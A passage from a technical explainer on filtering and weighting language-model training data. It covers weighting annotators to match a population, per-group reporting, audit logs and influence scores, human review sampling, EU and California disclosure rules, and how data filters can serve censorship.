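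Training a separate model for each group makes that choice explicit. Ali and colleagues did this using equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. The toxicity gap is less than half the 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. Members of each group also disagreed with one another, with agreement scores of 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A group-specific model can therefore hide the views of a minority within the group, just as a general model hides the views of the group.

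A developer can also combine several community models, weighting each by its community's share of the population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. It recommends training on measured distributions of people's values instead.

### Weighting annotators to match a population

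Survey researchers correct unrepresentative samples with density ratios like those described earlier, dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the sample. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied this method to classifiers of offensive tweets. They simulated a population divided equally between people who are more and less likely to take offence. In one training set, the less sensitive group supplied six of the nine labels on each tweet. The ratios give that group's labels a weight of 0.75 and the more sensitive group's labels a weight of 1.5. Because the second weight is twice the first, they duplicated the more sensitive group's labels.

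The unbalanced data made the classifier's probabilities less accurate, and the duplication restored their accuracy almost to the level achieved with representative data. The F1 score, which measures yes-or-no classification, hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem. For hate speech, where positive labels were rare, the method did not help overall, but it showed signs of helping on tweets where 40% to 60% of annotators saw hate speech.

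Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared weighting with filtering on the PRISM dataset. To filter, they randomly selected a panel of 145 people that matched US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. To weight, they kept all 1,394 people and weighted each by the probability of being selected for such a panel. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters using DPO, then had GPT-5.2 judge the answers against 75 principles drawn up with about 1,000 Americans. At the largest size, the model trained on filtered data beat the one trained on unweighted data in 62% of comparisons, while the model trained on weighted data beat it in 52%.

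Demographic balance probably doesn't explain the filter's large lead, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the filtered objective averaged over all possible panels. The lead must come from the particular panel or from training on less data. The filtered model made about 20 passes through its 5,737 pairs, while the other models made two through all 57,750. The filtered model stayed ahead when the researchers cut its training to about 12 passes, but that is still six times as many as the others made. Training on a smaller subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the US also beat weighting. Training on several random groups of 145 people would show whether representativeness matters here.

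A panel that matches a population's demographic traits may not match its opinions either. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the study's US group, so most of those representing American adults came from elsewhere. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Two people with the same age, education and politics can still disagree about most borderline prompts.

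Someone also has to choose the target population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weights its survey to match AI users, because matching all adults would tilt a sample of users towards the profile of non-users. That makes sense for describing a market, but for alignment there is a case for including non-users, since a model's answers can affect people who never use it.

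Choosing whose judgments count can reverse a majority. Suppose that 70% of people under 50 prefer A, but only 30% of older people do. If 75% of a model's users are under 50, then 60% of users prefer A. If only 45% of all adults are under 50, then 48% of adults prefer A. Switching from users to all adults changes the majority label from A to B, but changes a soft label only from 0.60 to 0.48. No weighting formula answers the question, raised in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), of what aligning a model to "the people" can mean when their preferences differ.

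### Reporting results by group

A developer can at least show the consequences of each choice by training one model per data treatment and comparing each model's preferences with those of each annotator group. The table shows this comparison for the example above, assuming each model learns its labels perfectly.

| Data treatment | Model's preference for A | Gap from under-50s | Gap from older people |
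|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 100% | 30 points | 70 points |
| Soft label, weighted to users | 60% | 10 points | 30 points |
| Soft label, weighted to all adults | 48% | 22 points | 18 points |

For agreement weighting and the 70% filter, the developer has to measure the preference, because it depends on the length of training or on the other data. The test questions must not be filtered, or they will leave out the cases where the filter did the most harm. It helps to report contested questions, such as those with 40% to 60% agreement, separately, because most of the questions in an overall average are easy ones on which every treatment does well.

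The report should also include how often the model gives each answer when sampled, since this can differ greatly from its preference probabilities. Each group needs enough annotators, because with 20 people, its measured preference on one question has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Small gaps on single questions are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. If the developer excluded inconsistent annotators from training, the report should show those annotators as a separate group.

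## Keeping a record that can be audited

Comparing models by group can show that a data treatment favoured some people over others, but finding the cause requires a record of what happened to each example. An auditor will want to know whether the developer used an example, how much weight it had, why, who decided, and how the model would differ without it. A good log can record all of this except the last, which takes further experiments because nobody has trained the model without that example.

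### What to write down

Every method needs a way to identify its examples. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes completely if a single character changes. It therefore identifies which version of an example the developer used. Anyone who has a text can also use its hash to check whether the dataset contains it, although one extra space will make the match fail.

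The table shows sample entries, with invented details, for the response that scored 0.58 earlier. Each row would also include the response's hash, the random seed of the training run and the name of the person who approved the rule.

| Method | Scorer | Values | Rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | Classifier, version 3 | Score 0.58 | Keep if above 0.60 | 0 |
| Fixed weight | Classifier, version 3 | Score 0.58 | Score/0.55 | 1.05 |
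| Weight from a frozen reference model | Reward model, version 2; value head, version 1 | Reward 0.58, expected reward 0.30 | exp(advantage/0.25) | 3.06 |
| Changing weight | Model at step 15,204 | Loss 1.90 | exp(−loss/2) | 0.39 |

For a filter, the last column shows whether the developer used the example. For a fixed weight, the auditor also needs the sum of all the weights and the number of passes through the data, because a weight of 1.05 means little by itself. If the developer draws examples in proportion to their weights, the record should show how many times each example was drawn, because that depends partly on chance.

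Weights from a frozen reference model depend on networks that never change during training. If the developer keeps copies of those networks, an auditor can recompute any weight years later.

Weights that change during training are harder to reconstruct, because each one depends on the model's current state, which depends on every earlier batch. Rerunning the training with the same seed may not reproduce them, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences grow over thousands of steps. The developer therefore has to log an example's weight every time the model trains on it, and save some intermediate copies of the model so that an auditor can spot-check the log.

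Most of these records take little space. A hash needs 32 bytes, and the score, weight and codes for the other entries bring each row to about 50, or 50 megabytes for a million examples. Storing the expected reward adds 4 megabytes. If the weights change during training, a log entry with the row number, step, loss and weight takes 16 bytes, or 48 megabytes over three passes. If training uses only one of every four candidates, the log should include the rejected ones too, which brings it to about 190 megabytes. The log becomes large only if all million weights are recalculated at every step, which produces 200 gigabytes over 50,000 steps. The texts themselves take about 2 gigabytes if they average 2,000 characters, and each saved copy of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes.

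The reasons for a decision take even less space, but developers rarely write them down at the time. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that documentation tends to turn improvised choices into a tidy story afterwards, which hides the points where someone could have objected. A dated list of every cut-off or value of β that the developer tried, with the results and the reason for rejecting it, would keep those points visible.

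### What happens to the discarded data

An auditor can check all of a filter's mistakes only if the developer keeps the examples it removed, even though its one-sentence rule makes it look like the most transparent method. In the earlier worked case, the lenient cut-off removed 880 examples, of which 180 were good. An auditor who has only the other 9,120 can find the bad examples the filter kept, but not the 180 good ones it removed.

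Developers should keep the examples they discard from fine-tuning data. If a filter drops 100,000 texts out of a million, storing them takes about 200 megabytes. For web data, where a filter may remove hundreds of millions of pages, developers can keep a random sample of perhaps 10,000, along with counts by source and by reason for removal. They have to delete some material, such as images of child abuse or personal data that someone has a right to have erased, but they can often still keep its score and the reason for removal. Someone else may already have filtered a downloaded dataset, so the record should include where it came from and what its creators removed.

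Weighting avoids this problem because the low-weight examples stay in the file, but it allows another kind of concealment. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents criticise a company, and the developer gives each of them a weight of 0.01 and every other document a weight of 1. The developer can truthfully say that the training data includes all the criticism, even though those documents, 1% of the total, carry only 0.01% of the weight.

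### Why a weight is not an influence

An example's weight doesn't show how much it changed the model. For a preference pair, Zhang and colleagues work out the influence formula in full. With an explicit weight added, it becomes

influence ≈ weight × β × σ(−margin) × (validation direction · pair direction)

The pair direction is the gradient of log p(chosen) minus the gradient of log p(rejected). The validation direction is the average of the same difference over a set of test pairs, weighted toward those the model gets wrong.

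As an earlier example showed, a pair with a weight of 0.3 can produce a larger update than one with a weight of 1 if the model's prediction conflicts with its label. But if that update is at right angles to the validation direction, the pair may have no influence on the behaviour the auditor cares about.

Influence scores depend on the validation set, so an auditor can choose a set that fits the question. Someone investigating how a model treats dialect can use validation pairs written in dialect and rank the training pairs by their influence on them. The ranking applies only to that question, and Zhang and colleagues warn that influence scores can overfit the validation set.

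The formula also assumes that the step from the current model is small and that the loss curves equally in every direction. If a dataset contains 50 near-identical copies of a false claim, deleting one changes almost nothing, so each copy looks harmless when the auditor tests it alone.

Computing influence for a whole dataset is slow. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the 5,000 training pairs took about six of the ten hours mentioned earlier. At that rate, a million pairs would take one processor 50 days, and the scores would describe the model at only one point in training. The faster combination of loss difference and margin selected sets that overlapped with the influence-based selection by 70% to 78%, but much of that overlap would occur by chance. In the paper's main experiments the method kept 50% to 64% of the data, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 50%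 to 64%.

Retraining gives a more direct answer. Doing it for every example is impractical, but an auditor can leave out one group, such as all the labels from one contractor, and retrain. As in the fair trial described earlier, the comparison should be with a model trained without a random set of the same size, and each version needs runs with several seeds.

Even a clear result from removing a group doesn't show which of its examples mattered, and the test can miss a group's effect if the rest of the data teaches the same things. To test a filter, the auditor has to put a discarded group back, which is possible only if the developer kept it.

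If weights change during training, removing one group of data also changes the weights of all the data that follows. The auditor can hold the remaining weights at their logged values to isolate the group's own contribution, or let the method recalculate them to show the result the developer would have got without the group. These two approaches can give different answers, so the auditor should report which one they used.

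### Reading weights as findings

Reliability-weighted DPO leaves most pairs at a weight of exactly 1, so the rest form a short list of pairs for a reviewer to check. However, in the test described earlier with a fifth of the labels flipped, only about 40% of the pairs it flagged were actually mislabeled. Exponential weighting changes every example's weight a little, so a reviewer can sort by weight but has no natural cutoff for which examples to check.

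Sparse and dense weights therefore need different checks. A reviewer can check sparse weights by reading individual examples, as long as they also read some unflagged ones. For dense weights, averages reveal more. Suppose a scorer marks every response in a dialect down by 0.05. With β at 0.25, this lowers each weight by 18%. Nobody would notice that in a single row, but it stands out when the reviewer compares the average weight of dialect responses with that of other responses of similar quality.

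A list of suspect examples is more helpful if it includes reasons, which the safety features that Shi and colleagues extract from a reward model can provide. GPT-4o described the feature that best separated chosen from rejected responses as content promoting harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. If a reviewer sees that this feature was active in a chosen response, they know to look for that kind of content. On 500 randomly selected features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same safety-relevance rating, from 1 to 5, more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. This supports the ratings, but a feature can be relevant to safety without being the reason for a particular label.

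### A sample for human review

Reviewers can answer most questions about a filter on a million-example dataset by reading 1,700 examples. The plan below assumes that the filter discarded 100,000 of the million.

| Examples to read | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random discarded examples | 400 | Estimate wrongful removals |
| Random kept examples | 400 | Estimate bad examples that remain |
| Examples just above and below the cut-off | 200 | See what the score is measuring |
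| Kept examples with the most estimated influence | 200 | Find costly mistakes |
| Discarded examples from five groups, 100 each | 500 | Compare wrongful removals between groups |

Comparing word frequencies before and after filtering can suggest which groups to include. For a weighted dataset, the lowest-weighted tenth of the examples can stand in for the discarded ones.

Two people should judge each example without seeing its score or what the filter did with it, and a third should settle disagreements over clear errors. At three minutes per judgment, the first two reviewers need a total of 170 hours. The developer should give the auditor a hash of the complete record before the auditor draws the sample. Any later change to the record would alter the hash, so the auditor could tell if the developer had edited the sampled examples.

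Suppose the reviewers find that 48 of the 400 random discarded examples were good and that 8 of the 400 random kept ones were bad. The estimates are then 12,000 good examples discarded, give or take 3,000, and 18,000 bad examples kept, give or take 12,000. The second estimate is much less certain because each example in that sample represents 2,250 others instead of 250. Reading 1,600 kept examples would halve the uncertainty. These totals should exclude the other three samples because the auditor chose them for being unusual. With 100 examples per group, a difference of less than about nine percentage points between two groups could be due to chance.

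### What the law requires

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to disclose example weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, in a format set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Developers must name their large public datasets, list the web domains they scraped most, pick one of three very broad size ranges for each type of data, and describe any data they paid people to label.

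Providers don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and the notice explicitly protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". In the template, they describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but not how they selected data for other purposes, such as making the model more capable. A developer can therefore list a source without disclosing that it gave that source a hundredth of its normal weight.

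Earlier proposals for the template went further. Open Future (2024), a civil-society organisation, wanted it to cover under- and over-sampling, annotation methods, and how processing affected the balance of the data. Since drawing an example twice has much the same effect as doubling its weight, reporting the sampling would have disclosed some of the weighting.

Regulators can ask for more. Annex XI of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires developers to document how they obtained, selected and filtered their data and how they checked it for bias. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's voluntary code of practice recommends about 300 words on selection and annotation, 300 on cleaning and other processing, and 200 on the reasons for the main design choices. A developer could explain a weighting formula in that space, but the form has no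 field for individual weights or for what happened to discarded data.

Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored 100% for transparency about data processing. Because the assessment follows the template, a developer can score 100% without mentioning data weights.

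The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Act's stricter duty on data governance, Article 10, covers labelling, cleaning and checks for bias, but only in high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duty for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment also widened the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias, which may help auditors who need to know which groups a filter affects.

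Since January 2026, California's law on training data has required developers to disclose "any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets" and its purpose (text published by FindLaw). Filtering clearly counts as a modification. Weighting the loss leaves the dataset unchanged, so a developer could argue that it doesn't count. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI is challenging the law in court, but that it was still in effect at the end of November 2026. Disclosures can be general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, for example, lists its sources as public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data.

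### Filters as tools of censorship

A government can hide information with the same filters a developer uses to remove instructions for making weapons. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that alignment methods will serve whatever values their owner chooses, and that researchers who improve them should plan for misuse. They count filtering as misuse if it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users.

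Their evidence comes mostly from China. They cite press reports that Chinese companies filter training data with lists of politically sensitive keywords, and that the regulator requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Some Western models avoid sensitive topics when users write in Simplified Chinese, because censorship has shaped the text available in that language. A developer can also censor through preference data by recruiting only annotators who hold the desired opinions. Reliability estimates based on agreement would then give low weights to any dissenters who were recruited anyway.

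This evidence shows that censors use filters, but not that alignment research has made censorship much easier. Keyword lists are far older than language models, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can ban a foreign model. Their case is stronger for newer classifiers, which can remove a viewpoint that no keyword list would capture. They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards also do harm.

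One proposal is for developers to release their alignment data and methods, at least to independent auditors. The release would expose censorship only if it included the keyword lists and classifier instructions, a sample of the discarded text, the rules for choosing annotators, and each topic's share of the total weight before and after treatment. A description of how a developer removes illegal content would not be enough, since criticising the government is illegal in some countries. Publishing everything would be risky, because a list of terms for filtering out biological threats also shows people what to search for. This is a reason to give such lists to auditors under confidentiality.

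Disclosure to the authorities doesn't help if the authorities are the censors. For that case, Ball and Hackemann recommend standard tests of what a model suppresses, which anyone can run without the developer's help. An auditor could ask about the same historical event in several languages and compare the answers. A refusal in only one language would be a warning sign, but it could be caused by a filter, low weights, refusal training or a shortage of text in that language. The auditor would still need the developer's records to determine the cause.
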